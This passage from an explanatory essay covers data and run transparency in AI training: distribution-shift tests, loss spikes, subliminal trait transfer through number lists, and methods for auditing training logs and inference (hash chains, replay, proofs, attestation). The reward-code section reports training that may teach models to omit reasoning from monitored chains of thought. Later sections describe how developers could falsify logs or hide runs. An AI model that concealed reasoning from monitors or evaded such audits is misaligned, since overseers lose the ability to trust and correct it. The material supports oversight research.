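The rule of thumb does not account for sample size. If nothing has changed, chance still produces an average PSI of roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of live inputs. With ten groups and 50 defendants that is 9/50, or 0.18, slightly more than the PSI from the real shift in the example. With 5,000 defendants it is about 0.002. Small samples also leave some groups empty, which makes the PSI infinite, so analysts replace the zero with a small number they must choose themselves.

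An analyst who tests 200 variables, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect ten alarms when nothing has changed. A stricter threshold removes most of these but misses some real shifts. Testing one variable at a time also misses changes in how variables combine. Suppose half the defendants in the training data are young and the other half have earlier arrests. If the live inputs have the same shares but all the arrests now belong to the young defendants, both PSIs are exactly zero. Checking every combination soon becomes impossible, since 20 yes-or-no variables have more than a million possible combinations.

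None of these tests can detect concept shift, however large the sample, because a log of inputs contains only draws from P(x). Suppose half of all defendants belong to group A, of whom 20% re-offend, and half to group B, of whom 40% do. If the two rates swap, the inputs look the same and the overall rate is still 30%, but a model trained on the old data now ranks the groups in the wrong order.

The swap can be detected only by comparing individual predictions with true outcomes. A court that predicts re-offending within two years has to wait two years for those outcomes. It also never learns whether the people it detained would have re-offended, and those people tend to have high scores. The outcomes it does get are usually arrests, so they have the same skew as Creel's training data.

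### Valid-looking inputs that are out of date

Tests for distribution shift compare many inputs at once, but a single wrong input can look ordinary and still spoil a decision. In *SARC-DQ*, Besanson (2026) gave AI agents a simulated ordering task in which the best quantity depended on the unit price. Some of the data had a hidden defect, such as an outdated price. Besanson then compared the cost of each order with that of the order the same agent placed when it saw the correct price.

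The cheapest of four Claude models placed a materially worse order in 60% of the cases with hidden defects. The most expensive, at about 15 times the price, did so in 62%, and none of the four flagged a problem with the data. A more capable model has no advantage here because a 120-day-old price looks like any valid price, and the text the model received did not include its age. In an early trial, an agent that almost entirely ignored the price made no such errors, but ignoring the price also made it bad at the task.

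Besanson also tested two automatic checkers. The one given only the content of the records caught 0% of the stale ones, while the one given their metadata, such as dates and sources, caught 100%. The design nearly guaranteed this result, since the first checker had no dates to work with. Neither checker caught a price whose unit had silently changed, or a wrong value within the plausible range. The content checker did catch every superseded record, because the old and new versions appeared side by side and contradicted each other. Although the metadata checker found more defects, it did not recover the losses overall.

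The airline's chatbot log should therefore contain the version of each retrieved policy paragraph and the time at which the software fetched it.

Besanson's own experiment also had a data fault in one pilot. The software cut off the agents' replies before the line that contained the decision, and the program that read the replies dropped nearly all of them. The analysis still reported that the hypothesis was supported, based on five usable pairs out of 100. The summary looked normal, but the count of records read exposed the fault. Besanson threw the result out and made a rule that any run with fewer than 80 usable pairs in 100 is invalid.

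### Training data as the program read them

Training software can also read different data from what its engineers expect. Suppose that eight loader processes each pick an eighth of a batch of 1,024 documents at random, but all eight start from the same seed. Each batch then contains only 128 different documents, each repeated eight times. The gradient is the same as for a batch of 128, so its random noise is about 2.8 times (the square root of eight) as large as it would be with 1,024 different documents. The dataset is fine, the seed in the log is correct, and the loss still falls, though less smoothly. A log of the document numbers each process read would make the fault obvious.

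Skipped documents are harder to notice, because the loader usually fills the gap with the next document and the number of batches stays the same. If the loader silently drops files above a certain length, the model trains on few long documents, even though the published description of the dataset lists them all. Comparing the number of tokens read from each source with the plan would reveal this.

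Poor shuffling creates a kind of distribution shift within the training run, because the model gets a long stretch of one sort of text. The loss then moves because that text is easier or harder to predict, and an engineer can mistake this for a change in the model. The open project Marin had this problem in 2025 with its 32-billion-parameter model. During a late stage of training, the team found that its simple shuffling formula mixed the data badly, and it repeated the stage with a better formula.

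Loss spikes are the best-known problem that depends on particular batches. In 2022, Google reported about 20 of them while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights. Its engineers restarted from a checkpoint roughly 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not return. Training on the same batches from a different checkpoint produced no spike, so the cause must have been the combination of those batches with the state of the weights at that moment, rather than bad data alone. Someone studying only the dataset or only the finished weights could not have found this cause.

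In its 2025 report on OLMo 2, the Allen Institute for AI found that many batches where spikes occurred contained long sequences repeating the same few characters. The same sequences did not always cause a spike, which fits Google's finding. To make training more stable, the institute removed documents in which a span of up to 13 tokens repeated 32 times or more, and also changed the architecture and the starting weights. A faulty chip can also cause a spike, so engineers should replay the batches on other machines before attributing it to the data.

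Software can also process inputs one way in training and another way in use. The engineer who tried to match Moonshot's Kimi service on vLLM traced part of the trouble to the server's software, which had left the marker that opens the model's turn out of the prompt. The model was therefore continuing text in a form that its training had not prepared it for. The omission would not appear in a log of the user's messages, only in a record of the exact tokens that entered the model.

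### Reward code that read the model's reasoning

In 2026 two leading AI companies found that the software scoring their models' attempts during reinforcement learning had been reading the models' chains of thought, which it was not supposed to do. Many models work through a problem in a chain of thought before answering, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. If the scores depend on the chain of thought, training can teach a model to leave out whatever lowers its score, which makes monitoring less useful.

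In its April 2026 risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

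Someone reading the reward code carefully could have found this bug before training began, so it is partly structural by the test that separates structure from run. The 8% is a fact about the run because it depends on how often training drew on each kind of task, and an engineer has to calculate it from the records.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought) argues that the error should have been easy to catch. Redwood, an AI safety research group, suggests that somebody could have read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that 100 random samples contain none of them is

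0.92^100 ≈ 0.00024

or about one in 4,000. The reader would have to know that the reasoning should not be there, and Redwood grants that miscommunication about this may have been part of the problem.

The same check would almost certainly have missed an earlier, separate error in the training of Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. A random draw of 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected one, and a 95% chance would have required about 30,000 samples. The affected episodes were concentrated near the end of training, so Redwood Research proposes focusing checks on the stages that most influence the final model. It also describes a test that can be run without a human reading the samples, which changes only the chain of thought in an episode and checks whether the reward changes.

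OpenAI had made this mistake too, although Redwood praised the company in the same piece for seemingly having avoided it. OpenAI built software to detect such exposure, scanned its past training runs, and found that graders (language models that score the attempts) had read chains of thought there as well. This affected 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Outside experts had not known about it before the scan, and apparently neither had OpenAI. The scan was possible only because OpenAI still had records of the old runs.

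OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little harm. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and a measure of how well monitors can use the model's reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern. The rest comes from effects too small for these measurements. Suppose that 0.1% of the affected attempts mentioned a wish for power and that the graders marked down only those. They would make up

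1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

of all attempts. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, which seems to be a slip.) The average scores would hardly move, yet over a very large run the model might learn to leave such remarks out. Redwood Research puts the chance that training suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%. The correct figure makes that a little less likely, but how much less depends on the total amount of training, which OpenAI treats as a trade secret.

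Anthropic's later models also had the problem. According to a news item from the brokerage Webull, a weak source, the company's August 2026 risk report states that reasoning had reached the reward calculation in at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that new controls aim for less than 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, it would take about 3,000 random samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a case. The item also mentions a bug in the training data that led Mythos 5 to learn some bad behaviours directly, when it should only have learned to flag them. Anthropic caught the bug during training. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed the disclosures on the presumption that the company had not silently left out the worst, a presumption that readers of such a report have to make.

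### What a perfect data log can still hide

Even if none of these faults occurs and the log lists every token in the right order, a reader may be unable to tell what a model will learn from the data. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that have no visible connection to the trait.

In the experiment, the researchers give a "teacher" model a hidden instruction, for example that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They use the remaining answers to fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same original model without the instruction, and then ask it about its favourite animal. In one of the original experiments, the share of answers naming the owl rose from 12% to about 60% after training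 on numbers from a teacher told that it loves owls.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, looked for the conditions under which this happens. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, and used 10,000 number lists per dataset. For each trained student they collected 100 answers to each of 50 questions. Their title refers to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights W₀ and trains only a small addition:

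W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

Here B is a table of numbers with r columns, A is a table with r rows, and α sets the size of the change. The number r, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be. For a weight table of 4,096 by 4,096, a rank of 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. Before training, 8.9% of the model's answers named the wolf. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the share was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32, 22.0% at rank 256 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. The rank with the strongest effect also depended on the animal (8 for cats, 64 for eagles), and dolphins showed no effect at any rank.

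The prompt mattered as much as the rank. Qwen models come with a standard opening instruction that gives the model's name and maker, and this instruction was present throughout the student's training. At rank 32, removing it at test time cut the share of wolf answers from 50.4% to 12.9%. When Nief and colleagues switched the trained addition on only while the model processed the word "Qwen", most of the effect for cats and eagles returned. An auditor who tested the student without its usual instruction could easily have concluded that the numbers were harmless.

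The effect is fragile in these models, as Nief and colleagues say, but their evidence does not establish that LoRA causes it. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method. Cloud and colleagues also transferred the ability to recognise handwritten digits between small networks trained without LoRA.

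Whichever side is right about the cause, the same 10,000 lists can pass on a preference in one run and have no effect in another, depending on a rank and a prompt that appear only in the record of the run. The lists contain no mention of wolves that a search could find. According to earlier work that Nief and colleagues cite, the signal is in the digits where the teacher and the student would make different predictions, and the effect vanishes if training skips those digits. An investigator needs the teacher's weights and its hidden instruction to find those digits. A data log should therefore record the model and full prompt that produced each piece of machine-written text. That information comes from an earlier inference run, whose owner may have deleted the record long before anyone trained on the output.

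## How an outsider can check a log

An engineer who reads their own company's log can usually assume that nobody wrote it to mislead them. A regulator or a customer can't. Suppose a company has promised to train a model only on licensed text, and it gives a regulator a log that lists nothing else. The log could still mislead the regulator in four ways:

- The company trained on pirated books and deleted those entries afterwards.
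- It wrote false entries during the run.
- The log is accurate, but it belongs to a different model from the one on sale.
- The log is accurate and belongs to the right model, but the company also trained on the pirated books in another run, which it never logged.

The regulator has to ask whether anyone changed the log later, whether it was true when written, whether it describes this model, and whether it covers every run. Methods for checking one of these often don't help with the others.

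### Fingerprints that expose later changes

A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. A developer can therefore commit to a file's contents by publishing its fingerprint. They can keep the file secret for now, but if they later produce an altered version, anyone can see that its fingerprint doesn't match the published one.

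A log grows with every step, so developers link the entries in a hash chain. Write r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the entries and H for the hash function:

h₁ = H(r₁)

h₂ = H(h₁, r₂)

h₃ = H(h₂, r₃)

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it. If someone edits r₁ after h₃ is public, h₁, h₂ and h₃ all change, and the new h₃ no longer matches the published one. One published fingerprint therefore lets an outsider detect later changes to any entry up to that point, or to the order of the entries.

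To check a single entry against a chain, an auditor has to recompute every later link. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. With four entries, the developer computes

a = H(r₁), b = H(r₂), c = H(r₃), d = H(r₄)

e = H(a, b), f = H(c, d)

root = H(e, f)

and publishes only the root. To show that r₃ was in the log, the developer hands over r₃, d and e. The auditor computes c from r₃, then f from c and d, then the root from e and f, and compares it with the published one. For a run of about a million steps, like that of Llama 3 405B, this takes 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes.

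The developer has to publish the fingerprint before the audit starts, for example by sending it to the auditor or posting it on a public blockchain. Otherwise they could rewrite the log and compute a new chain.

Neither structure shows whether the entries are true. If the spam filter's operator logs a score of 1.5 instead of the real −2.5 and then publishes the fingerprint, the chain protects the false entry as well as it would have protected the true one. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) writes that even a reinforcement learning log with an intact chain, whose recorded steps all replay exactly, "cannot establish that the recorder was honest".

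*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) lists further gaps in a scheme that posts fingerprints to a blockchain. The posting date proves that a record existed by then, but not when or whether the computation took place. Two parties can post conflicting records of the same job. Someone who is temporarily offline can also sign two versions of events and later reveal only one, and the blockchain will look consistent.

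### Recomputing part of a run

To find out whether the entries were true when written, somebody has to do some of the work again. A replay audit has four steps:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, then publishes a fingerprint that covers all of them and the log.
2. The auditor picks some intervals at random.
3. For each of these, the developer hands over the starting checkpoint, the batches, the settings and the random state, and the auditor checks them against the fingerprint.
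4. The auditor trains from that checkpoint to the end of the interval and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint and log entries.

The order matters. A developer who knew the auditor's choice in advance could falsify only the other intervals.

If m of the N intervals are false and the auditor recomputes k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

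where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N. The fraction is the chance that all k choices fall among the honest intervals. For N = 1,000:

| Intervals recomputed | One false | Ten false | 100 false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 5% | 40% | over 99% |
| 300 | 30% | 97% | almost 100% |

Sampling works well against a developer who cheats throughout a run but poorly against one who cheats once, and one false interval can be enough to matter. If a developer alters the weights in interval 400 and then trains honestly, every later interval will pass, because the developer computed it correctly from the altered weights.

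Replay also takes a lot of computation. Recomputing 300 of 1,000 intervals means repeating 30% of the run, which for Llama 3 405B would take about 6 million GPU-hours. Few auditors have that much hardware. An auditor who recomputed only 1% of the run, using about 210,000 GPU-hours, would most likely miss all ten false intervals.

The auditor also needs to check that the first checkpoint is the declared starting point, such as random weights from a known seed. Otherwise, the model could have had earlier training that the log leaves out. The logged fingerprint of the final weights also has to match that of the weights in use, which anyone can check for an open-weight model. But Meta made the final pre-trained weights of Llama 3 by averaging checkpoints, and many hosts compress a model before serving it. Steps like these change the fingerprint, so the log has to include them.

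The idea of replaying selected intervals comes from proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof-of-training-data, which added evidence from the model itself, since a model tends to memorize examples it was recently trained on. Researchers later showed that these schemes could be spoofed.

### ReplayAudit

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) is for customers who pay someone else to fine-tune a model, and it accepts only an exact match. In the main test, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 7 billion weights for 100 steps, saving a checkpoint every five steps. They planted three falsifications: a false loss at step 19, a false figure for the size of the weight update at step 35, and a skipped update at step 51.

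After sealing the log, the researchers drew ten steps at random to check. The first seven passed. The eighth was step 35, where the log gave the size of the update as zero and the recomputation gave about 0.085. The audit stopped there, having found one of the three discrepancies. The researchers then deliberately checked steps 19 and 51 and found the other two. An honest run passed. The random audit took 145 seconds, 40% as long as the training.

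If the auditor draws ten of 100 steps at random, the chance of including at least one of three false steps is 27%, although replaying from the nearest checkpoint also covers some of the steps in between. ReplayAudit tries to improve the odds by taking eight of the ten from the 15 steps with the most unusual logged values. An update of size zero is very unusual, so this falsification was probably easier to find than a careful one would have been.

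The ranking is useful only if the cheating stands out in the log. In six longer runs, three for each kind of cheating, the 15% of steps ranked most unusual included 9 of the 15 where the researchers had raised the learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 where they had skipped an update. With a smaller model, the ranking shortened audits by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate tests and lengthened them by 38% when the cheating consisted of skipped updates. The researchers chose the sample sizes for this comparison using their knowledge of which steps were false, which a real auditor wouldn't have. A dishonest trainer also writes the values that the ranking uses and can try to make them look ordinary.

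The researchers repeated 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, using the same type of GPU and the same software, and every step matched the original to the last bit. For the 7-billion-weight model, recording made training 13% to 50% slower, almost entirely because of the repeatable kernels. ByteDance's switch to deterministic training changed its step time by less than 0.01%, so better kernels could probably remove much of this slowdown.

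An honest trainer can fail an exact replay if a chip made an error without reporting it. The log then accurately records a wrong value, and a replay on working hardware will produce a different one. At Meta's rate of one faulty device per thousand, this would be common in a large run, so a mismatch is grounds for investigation but doesn't by itself prove that the trainer was dishonest.

### Training Witnesses

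In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) move most of the checking to the trainer's own machines. Their software writes a signed hash chain, which they call a tape, with an entry for every update. Each entry contains fingerprints of the batch and of the weights and optimiser state before and after the update. The state at the end of one entry has to match the state at the start of the next.

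Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the software first multiplies each table of weights by a fixed, much narrower table and hashes the result. The narrow table is chosen so that changing just a few weights always changes the result. The software also repeats a random 1% of the updates and compares the outcomes. For a model with 2 billion weights, these steps increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

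If each update has a 1% chance of a check, the chance of catching at least one of m false updates is

1 − 0.99^m

The chance of detection is 10% for ten false updates and 95% for 300. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection, but their result is for tampering spread evenly over training, in amounts that earlier studies found sufficient to poison a model. A verifier can also use the tape to check whether a particular text, such as a benchmark's answers, was in the training data.

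Liu and Sharma's program for checking and signing runs on the trainer's computer, although their title promises that outsiders can trust the training without trusting the trainer. They scramble the program's code and assume that the trainer can't alter or imitate it. That may be reasonable for academic papers, their main concern, but a large company with a strong motive could put far more effort into breaking the program. Their mathematical proofs assume a cryptographic method rather than scrambled code, and that method would be slower.

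### OVIG

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement for an exact match so that auditors can use a different type of GPU from the trainer's. An auditor repeats the training for one interval, then computes the gradient on one batch twice, once with their own final weights and once with the trainer's. Because of rounding, even honest runs on different chips give slightly different gradients. The researchers measured these differences on ten types of GPU and set the limits at three times the largest ones. They compare the whole spread of differences, not only the average, because an average could hide a large change to a few weights.

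The method wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps, even without the threefold margin. With the margin, the highest rate of wrong rejections was 1.1%, when Su and colleagues applied limits from one dataset to another. The method detected every tampered interval in the tests, in which the trainer dropped a tenth of each batch, reused old gradients, computed in lower precision or altered the inputs.

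These tests checked every interval, whereas a real audit would check only a few. In one set-up that Su and colleagues recommend, a run of a million steps is divided into 500 intervals, and a committee of five checks 25 of them. The committee has a 5% chance of catching a single false interval, and about a 40% chance of catching at least one if there are ten. For a job that trains only 25 million weights, saving checkpoints every 2,000 steps instead of every step cuts the storage from 91 terabytes to 46 gigabytes (in binary units).

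The reported figure of 14.3% for extra computing looks low, unless replaying a step takes much less time than running it originally. Five people who each repeat 5% of a run together repeat the equivalent of 25% of it.

OVIG makes up for the low odds of detection by requiring the trainer to pay a deposit, which the trainer loses, along with the fee, if any opened interval fails. The less the committee checks, the larger the deposit has to be. For the example job, it is about $493 if the committee opens 5% of the intervals and $2,436 if it opens 1%. The deposit may deter a contractor who wants to save on computing, but setting it requires an estimate of what cheating is worth. No realistic deposit would deter a company or government that expects a secret capability to be worth billions.

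### Checking a model's answers

For inference, the usual worry is that a host has secretly replaced the advertised model with a smaller or compressed one. But an auditor who repeats a request may get different words even from an honest host, because of rounding. *DiFR* therefore measures how large each disagreement is.

When a server picks a token at random, it typically gives each possible token i a total

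zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's raw score for the token, T the temperature and gᵢ a random number that the seed determines. The server outputs the token with the highest total. An auditor with the same weights, prompt and seed can feed the finished text through a trusted copy of the model and calculate the totals again. This is faster than generating the text, because the copy can process all the tokens at once. The score for the host's token c is

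score = max(zᵢ) − z_c

If the auditor's copy would have picked the same token as the host, the score is zero. Suppose the copy gives "Queens" a total of 9.02 and "New" 9.01, and the host wrote "New". The score is 0.01, and rounding could easily explain it. If "New" had a total of 6.5, the score would be 2.52, and rounding would be a poor explanation.

An auditor can seldom tell from one token whether the model was altered. Machines running the unaltered model match exactly on more than 98% of tokens, and a slightly altered model often still picks the same token in over 95% of cases. The auditor therefore caps the largest per-token scores, averages the scores over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from machines running the unaltered model.

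*DiFR* reports AUC, a measure of how well the averages separate honest hosts from faulty ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a model compressed to 4 bits, the AUC was above 0.999 with 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's memory of earlier tokens in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

The method works less well when the honest machines differ among themselves. When one mixture-of-experts model ran on a mix of GPU types, the average score could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, though it still detected both kinds of compression. Giving more weight to rare, large disagreements improved the results. One widely used inference program differed so much from another that the researchers left it out of the honest group. The user decides whether such a difference counts as noise or as a fault.

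Hosts can also send short fingerprints of the model's internal values. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression with these fingerprints. But the fingerprints show only that the model would produce these values if given this text, and a host could have generated the text some other way.

Comparing the meaning of two answers is a much weaker check than comparing their tokens. Alimoğlu tried it with a system that answers questions using a language model and a document search. A limit on the difference in meaning accepted 44 of 45 honest repeats and rejected 104 of 105 answers to other questions. But it also accepted 27 of 29 fabricated answers to the same question, even when the auditor repeated the request five times. More repeats give a better estimate of the difference, but they don't help if the limit is too loose. A limit calculated separately for each case rejected 19 of the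 29 fabricated answers.

### Proofs that keep the model secret

To use DiFR, the auditor needs the weights, the complete prompt and, unless the temperature is zero, the seed. Customers of an open-weight model can obtain all of these. If a company keeps its weights and hidden instructions secret, its customers can't run the check, though the company might let a trusted auditor use the secret material on its premises.

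A zero-knowledge proof avoids the problem in principle. It is a file that lets a reader check that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the secret numbers in it. However, these proofs are slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) tested one system, zkLLM, on a model with 7 billion weights and found that proving took 249 to 341 times as long as the inference. Newer systems are faster. *Sable* (2026) reports 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight and token for zkLLM, and 0.56 trillionths for each weight that a token uses for Anthropic's FlashProve, though on a newer GPU.

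These systems also prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model, while the real model runs in floating point. The outputs of the two versions can increasingly differ over a long answer, so an honest company may be unable to prove what its server wrote.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) works with the model as the server runs it. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. The server records intermediate values while it answers a request. The company then commits to those values and proves that a random sample of the calculations is correct to within a rounding tolerance. The customer learns nothing about the weights, hidden prompts or chain of thought, though work on hiding the model's general shape is unfinished.

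For a model with only 0.6 billion weights, producing an answer took 5.5 seconds and proving it took about 570, or 103 times as long. About 450 of those seconds were spent on a GPU. Checking the proof took 11 seconds on an ordinary processor. Song suggests proving a random 1% of answers, which would still roughly double a company's computing. This version also requires the auditor to choose the samples at random after receiving the commitment. An earlier version without that requirement took about 1,000 times as long as the answer, on a smaller GPU.

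With the default settings, a company could get just under half of the computation wrong in every answer and still pass. These settings are enough to expose a company that swaps the whole model, because then nearly every sampled calculation is wrong. Reducing the share of wrong computation that could pass to 10% would require 6.6 times as many samples.

An honest server can also fail the check. With PyTorch's default settings, three quarters of the values that Song checked in two operations were outside the tolerance, with differences up to 31 times the tolerance, because the software computed long sums in a low-precision format. Changing the setting fixed this and slowed the server by 1% to 3%.

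Companies willing to reveal some of the model's internal values can use a method that takes the server milliseconds instead of minutes. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the server puts all the intermediate values of an answer in a Merkle tree. The customer then follows a few random paths from the output back to the input and checks the arithmetic at each point. The formal guarantee covers only a server that uses a model with substantially different behaviour, so a lightly compressed copy might pass.

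Proofs of training exist too, but only for small jobs. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), proving one step of LoRA fine-tuning on 2,048 tokens took about 17 seconds, and checking the final proof took 0.2 seconds. A late step in the training of Llama 3 405B used 16 million tokens. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of tokens, one such step would take about 36 hours to prove on the same machine, and longer if the proof had to cover all the weights.

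Even a perfect proof of inference covers only the model's own calculation. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that a provider can run the advertised model and still invent the results of the model's tool calls. If someone tampered with the refund policy in a database that an airline's chatbot reads, the proof for the chatbot's answer would still be valid.

### Attestation

Replay and proofs check whether the declared program would produce the result, but they don't show that a particular machine ran it. As Alimoğlu notes, linking a record to an execution requires some form of attestation, a statement about a machine's identity or software that the machine signs with a key in its hardware.

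When the machine starts, each piece of software computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the next piece before running it and stores the fingerprint in a protected chip. The chip signs the list of fingerprints, and an outsider compares it with those of the approved software. Companies can require a match before a machine does any work. According to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a second-hand source from the Italian company noze, Anthropic and Pattern Labs published a design in 2025 in which a server gives decryption keys only to machines whose fingerprints match.

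If the approved software includes the program that writes the log, and that program signs its entries, the outsider has a reason to believe the log without repeating the work or seeing the weights. Running a model in a protected mode also reduces its output only modestly. Song cites measurements on NVIDIA's H100 in which the reduction was 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15.4% with one.

Attestation requires the outsider to trust the chip's manufacturer, keys and software. noze quotes NVIDIA's list of threats that its protection doesn't cover, which includes "Sophisticated Physical attacks". This is a serious gap for an auditor, because the company under suspicion usually owns the machines and can open them. Attestation also doesn't detect faulty arithmetic, so a GPU with a defective adder can run approved software, sign a valid statement and still log the wrong sum.

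### Runs that nobody logged

| Method | Did anyone change the log later? | Was it true when written? | Does it describe this model? | Does it cover every run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain or Merkle tree | Detects changes after publication | No evidence | No evidence | No |
| ReplayAudit | Detects changes after sealing | Tests sampled steps exactly | Yes, if the final fingerprint matches the weights in use | No |
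| Training Witnesses | Detects changes to the signed tape | Tests about 1% of updates, if the trainer can't alter the checker | Yes, if the final weights match the tape | No |
| OVIG | Detects changes after publication | Tests sampled intervals within a tolerance | Yes, if the final fingerprint matches the weights in use | No |
| DiFR | Needs a separate commitment | Tests outputs statistically | Yes, for the answers it tests | No |
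| FlashProve-Next | Detects changes after the commitment | Proves a sample of each answer's calculations | Yes, up to the permitted share of errors | No |
| Attestation | Only if the machine signs the log | Shows which software ran, if the hardware is secure | Only if the software also hashes the weights | No |

The last column follows from how the methods work. In the sampling formula, N is the number of intervals in the log that the developer submitted. An auditor who recomputes all N will catch every false interval among them but cannot find a different run, because none of its intervals are in the log. A cryptographic proof covers one committed calculation and remains valid whatever else the developer computed. DiFR can be used only when there is an answer to score. An attested machine signs a statement on request, so the auditor has to know that the machine exists.

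The problem also affects research that looks honest. A researcher could train the same model with 20 seeds, submit the log of the best run and delete the rest. Every entry in that log would be true and every replay would match. A leaderboard of certified runs, like the one Liu and Sharma opened, could therefore accept the result, and readers would mistake luck for an improvement.

Sometimes an unlogged run affects a logged one. If a company secretly trained a model and then used its weights as the "random" start of an official run, an auditor who generated the starting weights from the seed would see that they didn't match. But if the company used the secret model to generate training data for the official one, the batches would match their fingerprints and the replay would succeed. The experiments with number lists showed that such text may contain no visible sign of what it passes on to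 the official model.

An auditor could try to account for all of the company's computing time, and treat any hours that no log explains as a possible hidden run. Ordinary waste makes this difficult. Useful work made up over 85% of pre-training runs on Meta's Prometheus cluster. If 15% of a run the size of Llama 3's went to restarts, waiting and repeated steps, that would be about 3 million GPU-hours. The auditor would need trustworthy records of every interruption to be sure that the company hadn't used some of those hours for something else. The total would also leave out any machines the company had not declared, which an auditor can't find by reading its logs.

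## What can be learned only at the machine

Creel illustrates hardware problems with a telescope that hangs from a high-altitude balloon and measures the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation from the early universe. Powerful cosmic rays flip bits in the telescope's electronics and corrupt the data. According to Creel, pinpointing these errors requires knowing the hardware and the data stored in that particular run. Balloon experiments therefore use "space-qualified" circuits, which resist bit flips and can detect and repair any that still occur.

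Kearns takes Creel to be claiming that physical access to the hardware gives run transparency that nobody could get another way, and replies that a digital copy of the input data can give a limited form of it. But Creel asks only for knowledge of the hardware, and physical access is just one way to get it. The telescope is an odd example of the need for physical access, because it operates in space with nobody on board. A circuit can count the flipped bits it detects and send the count to the ground with the rest of the data, so people can learn something about the hardware without touching it.

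If the software makes Kearns's digital copy after the flip, the copy contains the wrong value, and nothing marks it as wrong. A copy made before the flip is more useful, because comparing it with the values the program used will reveal the difference, but the comparison won't show what changed the value.

### Three grades of access

An outsider can have one of three levels of access to a machine. At the first, they can only read the logs that its owner exports. At the second, they can also choose tests and run them over the network on the exact machine that did the work. At the third, they have physical access and are allowed to open cabinets, attach instruments and remove parts.

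| Fact | Exported logs | Remote tests | Being present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory errors that the hardware detects | Error counters show them | Can confirm them | Adds little |
| A defect that appears only at some temperatures | Seldom show it | Find it if the test reaches that temperature | Can control the temperature |
| A replaced part | Show it if somebody recorded it | Read the serial number that the part reports | Can compare that number with the one on the part |
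| Wiring | Show the planned layout | Transfer speeds suggest the real layout | Can trace the cables |
| Tampering | No evidence | May find changed software | Can find broken seals and damage |
| A machine missing from the inventory | No evidence | No evidence | Can find it if it is on the site |

Defects that depend on temperature or load are the best argument for the second grade. Ma and colleagues describe a cloud company that stress-tests each newly installed server, has it train a small language model for which the correct results are already known, and tests it again whenever a customer returns it. Such tests can easily miss a defect. Three of the 15 defective nodes in their study made no errors in the first experiment but some in the second, which used a deeper model. On two others, errors peaked in the first few steps, probably because starting a training job puts an unusual load on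 the whole system. A remote tester can recreate that load but has little control over the temperature of the room. Someone on site can turn down the cooling or move the chip to a test bench.

In the last two rows, the first two grades, logs and remote tests, both fail because they depend on a machine responding. The owner decides which machines respond and what software produces the responses.

### When engineers repair the evidence

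To return a faulty node to service, engineers may restart it, update its software or swap a GPU, and any of these can destroy the evidence. At ByteDance, a restart hid a known memory fault for a month. Engineers can still test a replaced GPU elsewhere, but with a different power supply, cooling and neighbouring hardware. Ma and colleagues suspect that some errors come from a combination of such causes. In that case, the GPU might work perfectly on the test bench, and nobody would know whether the fault had been in the GPU or in the server around it.

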